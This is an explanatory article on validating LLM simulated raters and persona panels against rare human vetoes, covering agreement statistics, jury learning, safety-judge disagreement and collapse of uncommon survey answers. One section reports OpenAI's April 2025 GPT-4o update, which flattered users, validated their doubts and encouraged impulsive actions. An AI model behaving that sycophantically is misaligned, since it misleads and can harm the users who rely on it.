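# Checking whether simulated raters reproduce rare but decisive human judgments

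## Simulated raters and the judgments that a few people decide

A simulated rater is a language model that produces the judgment a human rater would probably give. Developers use simulated raters in place of paid people to grade chatbot replies, label offensive comments, try out survey questions and compare product designs. Most of these judgments are routine, and one wrong grade among thousands does little damage. But a reviewer who notices a dangerous dose in a medical answer can stop a release that everyone else liked. A judgment is rare and decisive if few people give it, or few items draw it, and it changes the decision. A simulated rater can agree with people nearly all the time and still miss these judgments.

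Simulated raters come in two main forms. A large language model (LLM) judge receives instructions and an item, such as a reply, and scores or labels it without posing as a particular person. A persona panel is a set of simulated people. The developer describes each person, has the model answer as that person, and pools the answers. *Beyond a Single Judge* (2026), for instance, describes a system that draws panels from a pool of 1,000 personas to rate screenshots of AI-generated interfaces.

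Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) describes a more elaborate panel. Pew gave each human respondent a "digital twin", a model prompted with that person's demographic details, voting history and 71 further variables from an earlier survey. The twin answered the same questionnaire as the respondent, one question at a time, with its earlier answers kept in the prompt.

Simulated raters are attractive mainly because their ratings cost next to nothing. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, points out that expert ratings are expensive and slow to obtain, and *Metric Match* (2026) cites a price of up to $500 an hour for an oncologist's labelling. For survey work, Kutzner, Kacperski and colleagues (2026), in *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research*, say that simulated respondents can also cut months of fieldwork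 to a few days and stand in for people who are hard to recruit. They also distinguish uses by how good the simulator must be. One that misses an unusual complaint is acceptable for checking whether a question is confusing, but replacing human respondents or forecasting how the public will take a new policy requires much better evidence.

### Checking a simulator against people

To validate a simulated rater, a researcher compares its output with real people's judgments of the same items. The human data must be held out, meaning that nobody used them to build the personas, choose the prompt or tune the model. Otherwise the simulator may match those judgments only because the developer fitted it to them.

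Kim describes a common procedure in which a team collects expert ratings on convenient items, computes an agreement score, and lets the model take over if the score meets a chosen threshold. One of Kim's objections is that agreement depends heavily on what the raters judge. In a study of empathic communication that Kim cites, agreement between experts and models ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 across 21 dimensions (on weighted kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

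The Alternative Annotator Test, which Calderon and colleagues proposed in 2025, sets a more demanding standard. As *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) summarises it, the test leaves one human annotator out of a group and checks whether the model matches the others at least as well as that person does. The human sample can still be very small. For *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026), three graduate students each labelled 50 items per task, and the model judges passed on both tasks. A sample that size may be enough for a common judgment, but if people would veto 1 item in 100, about six in ten sets of 50 items would contain no vetoes.

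In Pew Research Center's *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (2026), the researchers used a January 2026 survey to settle the twins' configuration, then tested the twins on two later surveys they had held out. The twins' results differed from the human ones by an average of 11.3 percentage points in the January survey, and by 14.7 and 11.2 points in the later ones. The surveys covered different topics, so these figures cannot isolate the effect of the tuning. The later surveys had new questions, but the respondents were the same people whose earlier answers had gone into the profiles. The twins might do worse on a panel of strangers.

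Gallup, which checks simulated responses against its own probability-based panel, has more hopeful early results. For the general population, the simulated answers were close enough to the human ones to justify more work. Gallup points in particular to questions close to the topics of the interviews used to build its simulated people. Neither organisation's overall comparison tests for rare objections, because a simulated panel can get the large shares roughly right and still miss the small ones.

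### Three kinds of rarity

"Rare" can mean several things here, and each calls for a different test.

Sometimes only a few items are objectionable, but nearly every rater objects to them. For example, a household-advice chatbot might tell the user to mix bleach with ammonia once in several thousand replies. Two or three raters would be enough to settle whether that reply is acceptable. The hard part is getting such a reply into the test, so the researcher needs many items, or a deliberate search for bad ones, but only a few raters per item.

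In other cases few people object, but they object to item after item. Suppose the chatbot often makes light jokes about illness. Most readers don't mind, but perhaps 2 in 100, some of them recently bereaved, find every such joke intolerable. Any few of these jokes are enough as test items. But about nine times in ten, a group of five raters will include nobody who objects, and giving the same five people more jokes to read does not help. The researcher needs many raters per item to estimate the objection probability, which is the chance that a rater drawn at random from the target population objects to a given item.

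Finally, an objection may be rare because only a few raters would object, and only to a few items. For example, a reply might recommend a diet drink sweetened with aspartame, which people with the inherited disorder phenylketonuria have to avoid. If 1 reply in 100 contains a mistake like this and 1 rater in 50 knows enough to notice it, a random rater will object to a random reply once in 5,000 ratings. Adding more random raters and replies is a very expensive way to find such cases. The researcher has to pick out the dietary replies and also recruit people with the condition, or dietitians. The simulated panel needs such people too, and personas described only by age, sex and education won't include anyone with phenylketonuria unless the model happens to add that detail.

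### How a decision rule makes a few people decisive

How much a lone objection matters depends on how the ratings are combined into a decision. In an example from *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026), four men and four women rated one Reddit comment on a five-point scale from "not offensive at all" to "very offensive". Two of the men chose the second point and two chose the middle. Two of the women found the comment not offensive at all, one chose the middle, and one found it very offensive. If the five points are spaced evenly from 0 to 1, both groups have a mean of 0.375.

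Suppose a moderator is deciding whether to remove the comment. Under a mean rule that removes comments with an average rating above 0.5, it stays up whichever group rates it. It also stays up under a majority rule, which requires three out of four raters to choose one of the two most offensive points. A threshold rule removes a comment once a set share of raters objects. If that share is a quarter, the moderator would remove the comment based on the women's ratings but not the men's.

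A veto is an objection that blocks an item under the decision rule, whatever the other raters say. If "very offensive" counts as a veto, one such rating is enough for the women's panel to remove the comment. With four raters, this has the same effect as the quarter threshold, but in a panel of forty the threshold requires ten objectors while a veto still requires only one. The outcome under a veto rule therefore depends heavily on panel size. If 2 people in 100 would object, a panel of twelve has only about a one in five chance of including at least one of them.

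In the same example, Llama 70B was prompted to judge the comment as a woman. It assigned a probability of 0.84 to "not offensive at all" and 0.00, rounded to two decimals, to "very offensive". The model's leniency makes no difference under the mean rule, because the comment stays up either way, but it reverses the decision under the veto rule. One comment and four raters are no evidence about models in general.

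Some persona panels average their ratings by design. *Beyond a Single Judge* describes a system in which personas exchange opinions and revise their ratings, and the final score is a weighted average of the revised ratings. If a single persona still objects after the discussion, it can move the score only as far as its weight allows.

### Who sits on the panel

After choosing a rule, developers still have to decide whose ratings go into it. They can easily overlook this with an LLM judge, because a single model supplies all the ratings. Occhipinti and colleagues compared 23 open-weight models with real groups of annotators and found that, without a demographic profile in the prompt, the models best matched White, college-educated annotators. Adding a profile tended to move the predictions towards majority groups' judgments and away from those of minority groups, most strongly on offensiveness.

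*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) made the panel's composition an explicit choice in building classifiers that flag toxic comments. Such a classifier usually learns from the majority vote of its annotators, which discards the minority's labels before training begins. In jury learning, the developer instead specifies the characteristics of the jurors, typically twelve of them. The jury might have six men and six women, or extra seats for women when a comment concerns women.

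Each juror's rating is a prediction of how a real annotator would rate the comment. In the training data, five annotators from a pool of 17,280 rated each of 107,620 comments for toxicity, from 0 to 4. The system represents the comment's text, the annotator's groups, and the individual annotator as lists of numbers (embeddings). The text embedding lets the system predict ratings for a comment that nobody has rated. The group embedding lets it use information from similar people, which helps because most annotators rated only about twenty comments. The individual embedding captures how a person differs from those groups. A network of the kind that recommends films combines the embeddings into a predicted rating. To reach a verdict, the system randomly draws annotators who fit the specified seats and averages their predicted ratings. It repeats this for 100 juries and takes the median of the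 100 averages.

On comments absent from the training data, the predictions differed from individual annotators' ratings by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard classifier that gives the same answer for everyone. A version that used only the annotators' groups was off by 0.81 points. Group membership alone therefore accounted for less than a third of the improvement, which is a reason to be cautious about personas built from a few demographic labels.

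Gordon and colleagues then had moderators from Discord and Reddit compose juries. The 16 usable juries had 2.9 times the share of non-White jurors found in the original data, and on average their verdicts differed from the standard classifier's on 13.6 percent of comments. That figure probably overstates the effect of jury composition alone, because the prediction method changed too. Including a dissenter on a jury also doesn't ensure that the dissent affects the verdict. The verdict is a median of averages, which limits the influence of a few badly predicted jurors but also that of a lone juror who is right.

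### A release that some testers doubted

In a product decision at OpenAI, favourable aggregate results outweighed the misgivings of a few testers, who were real people rather than simulated ones. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions.

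OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what the company knew before the launch. Its offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared test sets, generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers, who spend time with each model before release, had said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. The release process included no specific evaluation for sycophancy that might have made their complaint more precise.

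OpenAI had to decide whether to withhold the update based only on the testers' impressions. It launched the update because the signals from users were positive, began rolling it back on 28 April, and later described the decision to launch as "the wrong call".

We can't say that the testers foresaw the problem, and the account is OpenAI's own, written after the fact. But their unease was about something the metrics did not capture, and under the company's procedure it could not block the launch. A simulator that perfectly reproduced the A/B results would also have supported the launch. OpenAI has since committed to blocking launches on qualitative signals even when A/B tests look good, which brings its rule closer to a veto. The stakes also grow with the number of users. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* puts ChatGPT's users at 500 million a week, and at that scale a harm that reaches one user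 in 10,000 reaches 50,000 people.

### Ten thousand replies

In an invented example, a chatbot has produced 10,000 replies, and real people would veto 100 of them under the rule in force. A simulated rater reads all 10,000 and vetoes 20 of those 100, along with 50 of the other 9,900.

| | People veto | People let pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator vetoes | 20 (hits) | 50 (false alarms) | 70 |
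| Simulator lets pass | 80 (misses) | 9,850 | 9,930 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The base rate is the share of items on which real people make the judgment, here 100 in 10,000, or 1 percent. A hit is a reply that both people and the simulator veto, and a miss is one that people veto but the simulator accepts. The hit rate, also called recall or sensitivity, is the share of human vetoes that the simulator reproduces, here 20 in 100, or 20 percent. A false alarm is a reply that the simulator vetoes but people would accept. The simulator vetoes 50 of the 9,900 acceptable replies, a false alarm rate of about 0.5 percent. Precision is the share of the simulator's vetoes that people would agree with, here 20 in 70, or about 29 percent.

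Hit rate and precision matter to different users of the simulator. A team that sends the 70 vetoed replies to human reviewers uses the reviewers' time well, since 20 of them are real problems and 70 replies picked at random would contain fewer than one on average. A team that uses the simulator in place of the reviewers releases the 80 misses along with the 9,850 acceptable replies. If the simulator outputs only yes or no, that team cannot tell them apart.

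## Why aggregate scores barely register a missed objection

The simulator in this example misses 80 of the 100 replies that people would veto, yet its accuracy, the share of all replies on which it gives the same verdict as people, is 98.7 percent. Accuracy counts the 20 correct vetoes together with the 9,850 acceptable replies that the simulator let pass. A program that let every reply pass would be right about 9,900 of them, or 99.0 percent, so choosing by accuracy would favor it over the simulator even though it misses all 100 vetoes.

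To see why, write b for the base rate, h for the hit rate and f for the false alarm rate. People veto a share b of the items, and the simulator is right about a share h of those. People accept the remaining 1 − b, and the simulator is right about a share 1 − f of those. So

accuracy = b × h + (1 − b) × (1 − f)

which here comes to 0.01 × 0.20 + 0.99 × 0.995, or 0.987.

The base rate determines the weight of the hit rate in this sum. If people veto 1 percent of replies, the hit rate counts for 1 percent of the score. If the simulator caught all 100 vetoes with no extra false alarms, its accuracy would rise from 98.7 to 99.5 percent. If it no longer caught the 20 vetoes it now catches, its accuracy would fall to 98.5 percent. Catching every veto instead of none therefore raises accuracy by only one percentage point. On a test of 1,000 randomly chosen replies, sampling error can move the measured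 accuracy by about 0.7 points in either direction, enough to hide much of that difference.

The false alarm rate has the other 99 percent of the weight, so a simulator beats the program that never vetoes only if its hits outnumber its false alarms. A simulator that caught all 100 vetoes and raised 101 false alarms would be a very useful filter, since people would agree with about half of what it flagged, but its accuracy would be 98.99 percent, just below the 99 percent for never vetoing. A developer who tunes a prompt for accuracy therefore has a reason to make the simulator veto less. In the running example, removing all 70 of the simulator's vetoes, good and bad, improves its score.

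### Finley's tornado forecasts

Meteorologists ran into this problem in 1884. From March to May, John Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, issued experimental forecasts twice a day for 18 districts of the central and eastern United States. He classed conditions as favourable or unfavourable for tornadoes, usually over the next eight hours. That July he published his results, in which more than 95 percent of the forecasts were correct. Murphy (1996) pools them as follows in *The Finley Affair*.

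| | Tornado observed | No tornado observed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado forecast | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| No tornado forecast | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley was right 2,708 times out of 2,803, or 96.6 percent. Two months later G. K. Gilbert replied in the same journal that a forecaster who predicted "no tornado" every time would have been right 98.2 percent of the time.

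Finley's forecasts contained a good deal of information about tornadoes, although Gilbert's reply is sometimes taken as proof that they were worthless. Finley caught 28 of 51 tornadoes, a hit rate of 55 percent, with a false alarm rate of 2.6 percent. CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a teaching page on forecast verification, calculates that 100 warnings issued at random would have caught about two. Finley's percentage both overstated his method's success and ranked it below a method with no information.

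Gilbert called it a "serious fallacy" to treat the two kinds of forecast as equally difficult. M. H. Doolittle, a mathematician who returned to the case in 1888, said the error was averaging success rates over two very different classes of prediction. His diagnosis fits the formula above, where accuracy is an average of two success rates and the base rate sets the weights. The weights don't depend on how difficult tornadoes are to forecast or how much damage a missed tornado does. Murphy also quotes an 1890 paper by Nichols, who argued that a modest probability can justify a tornado warning when it would not justify an ordinary weather prediction, because the event matters more. For the same reason, a modest probability of a veto over a dangerous dose can justify a warning.

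Between 2001 and 2010, observers in the Max Millennium programme issued watches for major solar flares. *Performance of Major Flare Watches from the Max Millennium Program (2001-2010)* (2015) puts the accuracy of these watches at 93.8 percent, which is lower than the observers would have scored by never issuing one.

Scoring only the days with tornadoes, or only the replies that people vetoed, doesn't solve the problem, because a forecaster can then do well by always predicting disaster. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) point this out in *Forecaster's Dilemma*. Later scores designed for rare events take into account both the hit rate and false alarms.

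### Means and correlations

Many validation studies compare ratings on a scale, which makes a missed objection even harder to see. Suppose 100 people rate a reply from 1 (no objection) to 5 (unacceptable), and two of them give it a 5. A simulated panel reproduces the other 98 ratings exactly but turns both 5s into 1s. This lowers the total by 8 points and the mean by 0.08. If ratings have a standard deviation of 1, the means of two groups of 100 people drawn from the same population would often differ by more than that.

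The mean also doesn't distinguish many small disagreements from a few large ones. Eight people who move from 1 to 2 raise it by 0.08, the same as two people who move from 1 to 5, but the two cases have opposite outcomes under a veto rule.

Averaging over replies dilutes the error a second time. If 100 of 10,000 replies draw two such objectors each, and the panel misses them but makes no other errors, its mean error over all replies is 0.0008, which rounds to 0.00 at two decimals.

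Correlation, the other common choice, measures whether the simulator's ratings rise and fall with people's from one item to the next. Most of that movement comes from ordinary differences in quality. Suppose the item means have a standard deviation of 0.5 and the simulator tracks them perfectly, except that it misses the two objectors. If they object to a random half of the items, the correlation is still about 0.997. If they object to 1 percent of the items, it is 0.9999. If the same two people object to every item, as with the bereaved readers who find every joke about illness intolerable, the simulator's mean is 0.08 too low everywhere, but the correlation is exactly 1 because adding a constant to all the ratings does not change it.

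Correlation does fall when a simulator misses items that nearly everyone rejects. Suppose ordinary replies average 2 on the scale, with the same spread as before, but everyone rates 1 reply in 100 a 5, and the simulator rates those replies as if they were ordinary. The correlation drops to about 0.85, or to 0.98 if there is only 1 such reply in 1,000. Even the larger drop would be hard to interpret in practice, because a real simulator also makes routine errors and many researchers would be content with 0.85.

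### What a correction for chance repairs

Cohen's kappa, introduced in 1960, compares the observed agreement with the agreement to be expected if the two raters' verdicts were unrelated. In the form given in *The Dutch Draw* (2022),

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In the running example, people veto 1 percent of replies and the simulator vetoes 0.7 percent. If their vetoes were unrelated, both would veto 0.007 percent of replies and both would accept 98.307 percent, so chance agreement is 98.314 percent. Actual agreement can exceed this by less than 1.7 points. The simulator's agreement exceeds it by about 0.4 points, which gives a kappa of 0.23. The program that never vetoes agrees with people 99 percent of the time, but that is also its chance agreement, so its kappa is 0.

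Unlike accuracy, kappa ranks the two correctly. It also corrects for chance agreement, so it can be low even when raw agreement is high. In a comparison of AI providers' commercial recommendations, *Divergent Recommendations, Convergent Diagnoses* (2026) found raw agreement of 95.1 percent, but a kappa of only 0.29, because chance alone would produce 93.0 percent agreement. On the widely used Landis and Koch scale, values from 0.21 to 0.40 count as "fair" agreement, and a simulator that misses four vetoes in five would also fall in that range.

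But kappa still combines missed vetoes and false alarms into one number. A second simulator that catches 80 of the 100 vetoes and raises 480 false alarms would also have a kappa of 0.23. A team would have reason to prefer one simulator over the other, because with the first it would release 80 replies that people would have vetoed, and with the second it would release 20 but have to check 560 flagged replies to find the other 80.

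Kappa also changes with the base rate, even when the simulator's behavior stays the same. In the figures below, the hit rate is always 20 percent and the false alarm rate is always about 0.5 percent.

| Base rate | Simulator's accuracy | Accuracy of never vetoing | Simulator's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 59.7% | 50.0% | 0.19 |
| 10% | 91.5% | 90.0% | 0.29 |
| 1% | 98.7% | 99.0% | 0.23 |
| 0.1% | 99.4% | 99.9% | 0.06 |

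Accuracy rises steadily as vetoes become rarer, even though the simulator misses the same share of them in every row. Kappa rises at first and then falls towards zero, because false alarms, at a rate of 0.5 percent, come to outnumber the vetoes the simulator catches. A kappa measured on a test set where people veto 10 percent of the items therefore does not apply to a product where they veto 1 in 1,000.

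Kappa also becomes unstable at extreme base rates. If people veto one reply in 100 and a simulator raises no false alarms, kappa is 1 when the simulator catches that veto and 0 when it misses it. Kappa can even be negative when raters hardly differ. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), two annotators rated summaries of legal issues on a five-point scale and gave nearly everything a 4 or a 5. On one criterion they chose the same score 78.6 percent of the time and were never more than a point apart, yet kappa was −0.11.

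Statisticians disagree about how to read such results. According to *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* (2023), Gwet objects that kappa estimates chance agreement as if raters assigned every rating at random, and Kraemer and colleagues answer that high reliability is hard to achieve when the subjects are nearly all alike. For rare vetoes, Kraemer's side has the stronger argument. If almost all the replies are acceptable, agreement on them is weak evidence that a rater can recognise the few that are not, and a low kappa reflects that.

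For a researcher looking for missed vetoes, the proposed replacements for kappa bring back the fault that kappa had removed, since both score the program that never vetoes higher than the running example. *Interrater agreement statistics under the two-rater dichotomous-response case with correlated decisions* (2024) describes a prevalence-adjusted kappa, which averages the table's two agreement cells, and its two disagreement cells, before applying the usual formula. The running example then has 4,935 agreements of each kind and 65 disagreements of each kind. Chance agreement becomes exactly one half, and the adjusted kappa is 0.974, compared with 0.980 for the program that never vetoes. Gwet's coefficient, AC1, is 0.987 for the running example and 0.990 for the program that never vetoes. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) cites simulations in which AC1 varied less from sample to sample than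 several versions of kappa, but also cites a warning from Vach and Gerke that AC1 rests on a different model and cannot simply be substituted for kappa.

In 1888 Doolittle devised a chance-corrected version of Finley's percentage, which is algebraically the same as Cohen's kappa and comes to 0.355 for the tornado forecasts. He did not claim any scientific value for it, and wrote that removing chance from mixed percentages "merely renders their worthlessness less apparent".

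### Safety judges that agree on "safe"

One label often dominates in safety evaluation, which can make raw agreement look much better than it is. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) asked six LLM judges, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, to answer six yes-or-no questions about each reply to a set of queries. One question was whether the reply was safe, and others concerned refusals, warnings and cultural sensitivity. Of the queries, 300 asked for advice in regulated fields such as finance or for automated decisions about people, and 56 dealt with more obvious harms such as violence. The researchers also had the queries and replies translated into five languages.

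Vishnubhotla and colleagues measured agreement with raw overlap and Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that works for any number of raters and is read on the same scale. When judging the safety of the English advice replies, the judges overlapped 73.77 percent of the time, but alpha was −0.04. In the violence group, overlap was 91.95 percent and alpha was 0.60, so the judges did share some idea of what was unsafe there. Vishnubhotla and colleagues attribute the gap between overlap and alpha to the dominant label. When judges call nearly everything safe, their overlap is high even if they disagree about the difficult cases.

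One judge, Command-A, showed the same pattern when compared with itself. Across the six language versions of the advice replies, it gave the same safety verdict 98.67 percent of the time, but its alpha was 0.09. Nearly all of the agreement was on "safe" verdicts. The two figures imply that when Command-A called a reply unsafe in one language, it called the same reply unsafe in another only about one time in ten.

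Unlike the other five judges, Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled most of the advice replies unsafe, on the grounds that a language model should not give such advice in regulated fields. If real people would raise that objection, a majority vote of the six judges would miss it. The study has no human labels and only compares the judges with one another, so it can't show whether people would raise the objection or what any judge's hit rate is.

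The researchers also read some of Gemini's verdicts by hand. The replies often stated a predicted credit score or hiring decision without any disclaimer, and the judge tended not to flag the missing warning. In one case it marked the Hindi translation unsafe for lack of warnings but passed the English original, which also lacked them. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend reporting raw and chance-corrected agreement together, because alpha can be misleadingly low when one label dominates. Newer judges may well be more consistent, but their raw agreement would still be inflated because the inflation comes from the mix of labels.

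### A replacement test on a hundred items

Some validation designs go beyond a single agreement score and test whether a model can replace a human annotator. The Alternative Annotator Test, described earlier, requires the same annotators to label every item. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement. For each item, it draws three human labels and replaces one with the model's. It then computes Krippendorff's alpha for the all-human labels and for the mixed labels, and repeats the procedure on hundreds of random resamples of the items. The model passes if, in at least 95 percent of the resamples, alpha for the mixed labels is no more than a set margin below alpha for the human labels. By default, that margin is a tenth of the human disagreement (1 minus alpha).

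The test is meant to show that the model preserves the signal that annotators share, so that it can help produce one label per item. There is some evidence that the test does this well. For one set of photographs with known correct labels, 9 combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as the average human annotator, and 8 of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed.

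Omar and colleagues report that about 100 items often suffice, and that yes-or-no labels need more. In their simulations with four labels, the test used with 100 items accepted 88 percent of the models that were less noisy than the simulated humans, and with 200 items it accepted 98 percent. They drew the label frequencies at random and did not design these simulations to study a label that occurs once in a hundred items.

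If 1 percent of items draw a veto, a random sample of 100 items will contain one veto on average. About 37 percent of such samples will contain none, so they can't show whether the model would reproduce one. This calculation does not come from Omar and colleagues.

More items do not necessarily solve this, because agreement between annotators comes mostly from the common labels. Suppose annotators sort replies into three equally common ordinary categories, plus a veto that they all give to the same 1 percent of replies. Any two people disagree on a fifth of the ordinary replies. A model agrees with people on these as often as another person would, but it puts every vetoed reply into an ordinary category. Replacing a person's label with the model's lowers alpha from about 0.706 to 0.695. The permitted loss is 0.029, so with enough items this model would pass while missing every veto.

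If the task is only to answer yes or no on the veto, agreement on the ordinary categories no longer keeps alpha high. If annotators unanimously vetoed 1 percent of the items, a model that never vetoes would lower alpha from 1 to about 0.5 and fail the test, provided the sample contained enough vetoes to show the drop. But when only a few people object, the annotators themselves may agree barely more often than by chance, and Omar and colleagues advise against using the test when human alpha is below 0.2.

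They also warn that a model can pass while disagreeing with a smaller group of annotators, and they propose running the test within each group when that matters. On DICES-350, a set of conversations that people had rated for safety, four models passed when the labels came from all the annotators. Only Gemma 3 12B also passed in each of 13 demographic groups. The other three, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two versions of GPT-5.6, failed among the Latinx annotators. The group version requires at least three labels per item from every group. It still tests what the members of a group have in common, so it can also miss an objection that 1 in 50 of them would raise.

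## How persona panels lose uncommon answers

A panel of 500 personas can contain very few different opinions, because developers often describe each persona by only a handful of attributes, and a model tends to give the same answer whenever it receives the same description. Even a panel this large may therefore lack the few objectors one would expect among hundreds of people.

Suppose each persona consists of a sex, an age band, a region and a level of education, so it describes a group of people rather than one person. If the survey asks about visits to an emergency room, perhaps a fifth of the real people in the group have made one. The model, asked to answer as a member of the group, gives the most likely answer, which is no, and gives the same answer if asked again. It also answers no for every other group, since most people in each group have not been to an emergency room, so the panel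 reports no visits.

In symbols, let w be a group's share of the panel and p the share of real people in that group who would give a certain answer. Then

human share = sum of w × p over all groups

but if every persona gives its group's majority answer,

panel share = sum of w over the groups where p is above one half

If only a minority of each group gives an answer, its share of the panel's answers is zero. Adding more personas with the same descriptions doesn't change this. The same process raises an answer's share to 100 percent when most people in every group give it.

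Some real models are almost this rigid. In *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels*, Doudkin (2026) had two models answer a question about recent life events 500 times for each of three demographic groups from a US election survey. Each group's persona prompt was identical every time. The sampling temperature, which controls how much randomness enters the answers, was 1.0, so the answers could vary. Even so, between 6 and 11 of the 13 options never came up in 500 answers, depending on the group and the model.

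### Options that nobody chose

In the main experiment, Doudkin built panels of 500 personas, each with four demographic attributes, and gave them questions from published surveys that let people choose several options. The prompt told the model to answer as this specific person would, "based on what is typical and plausible" for someone with those characteristics. The main results cover three questions:

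- a US question on media use, with 5 options, answered by three models
- a US question on life events, with 13 options, answered by five models
- a German question on important issues, with 16 options and a maximum of two choices, answered by three models

There are 128 option slots, counting each option once for every model that answered the question. Doudkin excluded three other questions from the main results, mostly because the simulated population didn't match the one surveyed.

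An option has zero coverage if no respondent in a panel of a given size chooses it. A researcher can check for this without human data. With human data, the researcher can also compute the unexpressed human prevalence, the sum of the percentages of real people who chose each zero-coverage option. This sum can exceed 100 because one person may choose several options.

Of the 128 slots, 66 were empty, and some of the missing answers were common. In the US survey, 22.1 percent of people had visited an emergency room, but no persona had on two of the five models. In Germany, 23 percent of people named immigration as an issue, but no persona did on two of the three models. Government debt, which 12 percent of people chose, was missing from all three panels. The worst case was Claude Haiku 4.5 on the German question, with 10 of 16 options empty and an unexpressed prevalence of 108 points. Real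 Germans' choices add up to 192 points, so the empty options accounted for more than half of their choices.

Doudkin calls this support collapse. Rarer answers were also missing: no persona on any of the five models had married, had a child or been a victim of crime, which 3.7, 2.5 and 3.9 percent of real respondents reported. A single missing answer is weaker evidence of collapse when the answer is this rare, because the 500 US personas shared only 120 distinct prompts. If each distinct prompt counts as one independent draw, a panel that matched the real respondents would miss a 2.5 percent answer about one time in twenty, but would almost never miss a 22 percent answer.

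To test whether the instruction to answer with what is typical caused the missing answers, Doudkin removed it and repeated the life-events question on Claude Haiku 4.5, then tried a prompt that asked for one person drawn at random from everyone with those attributes. Eight of the 13 options stayed empty with the original wording and with both alternatives, though the random-person prompt reduced the average error from 9.4 to 7.8 points.

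These omissions barely affect the mean error. Leaving out the 2.5 percent of people who had a child adds 0.19 points (2.5 points divided by 13 options). Leaving out all three rare life events adds 0.78 points, while the panels' mean errors ranged from 8.8 to 11.8 points. Choosing a model by mean error can even favor one that omits more answers. GPT-4o mini left only 3 of the 13 options empty but had a mean error of 11.2 points, while Claude Haiku 4.5 left 9 empty and had the lowest error of the five models.

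### Asking for a probability instead of an answer

Doudkin also tested a simple remedy. In a separate call, each persona estimated the chance, from 0 to 100, that it would choose each option, and the panel's share for each option was the average of these estimates. A persona with a 20 percent chance of having visited an emergency room can then report 20 percent instead of answering no.

This method left none of the 128 slots empty. On the two US questions, which had no limit on the number of choices, the probabilities also lowered the mean error in all eight comparisons, by 4.5 to 7.3 points. Full coverage requires only that every number be above zero, and the method doesn't guarantee even that. In one of the three demographic groups, women over 65 in the South with a four-year degree, GPT-4o mini gave 8 of 13 options a probability of exactly zero.

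The German question allowed at most two choices, and there the probabilities did worse than the single answers on two of the three models, by 10.5 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 20.5 for GPT-4o mini. Those models had rated each issue without regard to the limit. Their probabilities implied that the average German would name 6.2 or 7.6 issues, depending on the model, while real respondents named 1.9 on average. Doudkin then scaled down each persona's probabilities so that they added up to at most two choices, and the probabilities did better than the single answers on all three models. This correction uses no human answers, though Doudkin devised it after seeing the problem.

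The remedy has a more serious weakness for rare answers. Doudkin sorted the options across all six questions by how often people chose them. In the least-chosen third, the single answers were closer to the human figures than the probabilities were, by 4.3 points on average. For example, 1.9 percent of men aged 30 to 44 in the South with no more than a high-school education had married. GPT-4o mini's single answers put this at 0 percent and its probabilities at 22.2 percent. Zero is much closer, so a simulator again gets a lower mean error by leaving out a rare answer, but 22.2 percent is too far off to be a useful estimate.

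Even a small overestimate matters under a veto rule. The lowest average probability for any option in the national surveys was 1.7 percent. If a developer simulated a twelve-person panel by drawing twelve votes on each harmless reply, each with a 1.7 percent chance of being an objection, about 19 percent of harmless replies would receive at least one veto.

### Whose probability is it?

A positive probability also doesn't show that the right people would object. For the light jokes about illness that 2 readers in 100 find intolerable, every persona in one simulated panel of 100 might report a 2 percent chance of objecting. In another, two recently bereaved personas might report 100 percent and everybody else zero. Both panels average 2 percent, but only the second shows who would object. A developer couldn't use the first to decide whom to recruit for a follow-up. A persona's estimate also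 doesn't show what it would answer if it had to choose, because it could give an option a 5 percent chance and still never select it.

Doudkin checked how much the probabilities depended on the persona. For each persona, he drew a set of answers from its probabilities, then compared how often pairs of options occurred together in the panel and among real respondents. He then repeated the comparison after shuffling the probabilities among the personas, which preserves every average but removes any link between the probabilities and the persona. On the life-events question, shuffling raised the error only slightly, by about 0.1 points at most. On the media-use question, the shuffled panels matched real respondents more closely than the original panels did for all three models.

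A good average doesn't require personas. Doudkin asked the same models directly what percentage of the population would choose each option. Over nine comparisons, these direct estimates had a mean error of 6.3 points, compared with 12.4 for the panels' single answers and 5.3 for the panels' probabilities after they were scaled on the German question.

The probabilities do carry some information about groups. Across 30 demographic groups, they tended to be higher where the human share was higher, with a median correlation across options of 0.79 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.86 for Gemini 3.7 Flash. Doudkin picked groups that spanned a wide range, which probably inflated these correlations. The overall levels were off by about 4.5 percentage points, more than twice the size of an objection raised by 2 percent of people. Correcting the probabilities with human data from ten groups reduced Claude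 Haiku 4.5's error on the remaining groups from 6.1 to 4.4 points, slightly better than assuming that every group matches the national figures.

Doudkin works for Minds AI Labs and declares a commercial interest in synthetic-panel simulation. The negative results are easier to trust because the study tests none of the company's products and its central finding is awkward for anyone who sells such panels by pointing to matching averages. The case for probabilities would benefit from a replication by someone without a commercial interest.

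### Ratings with too little spread

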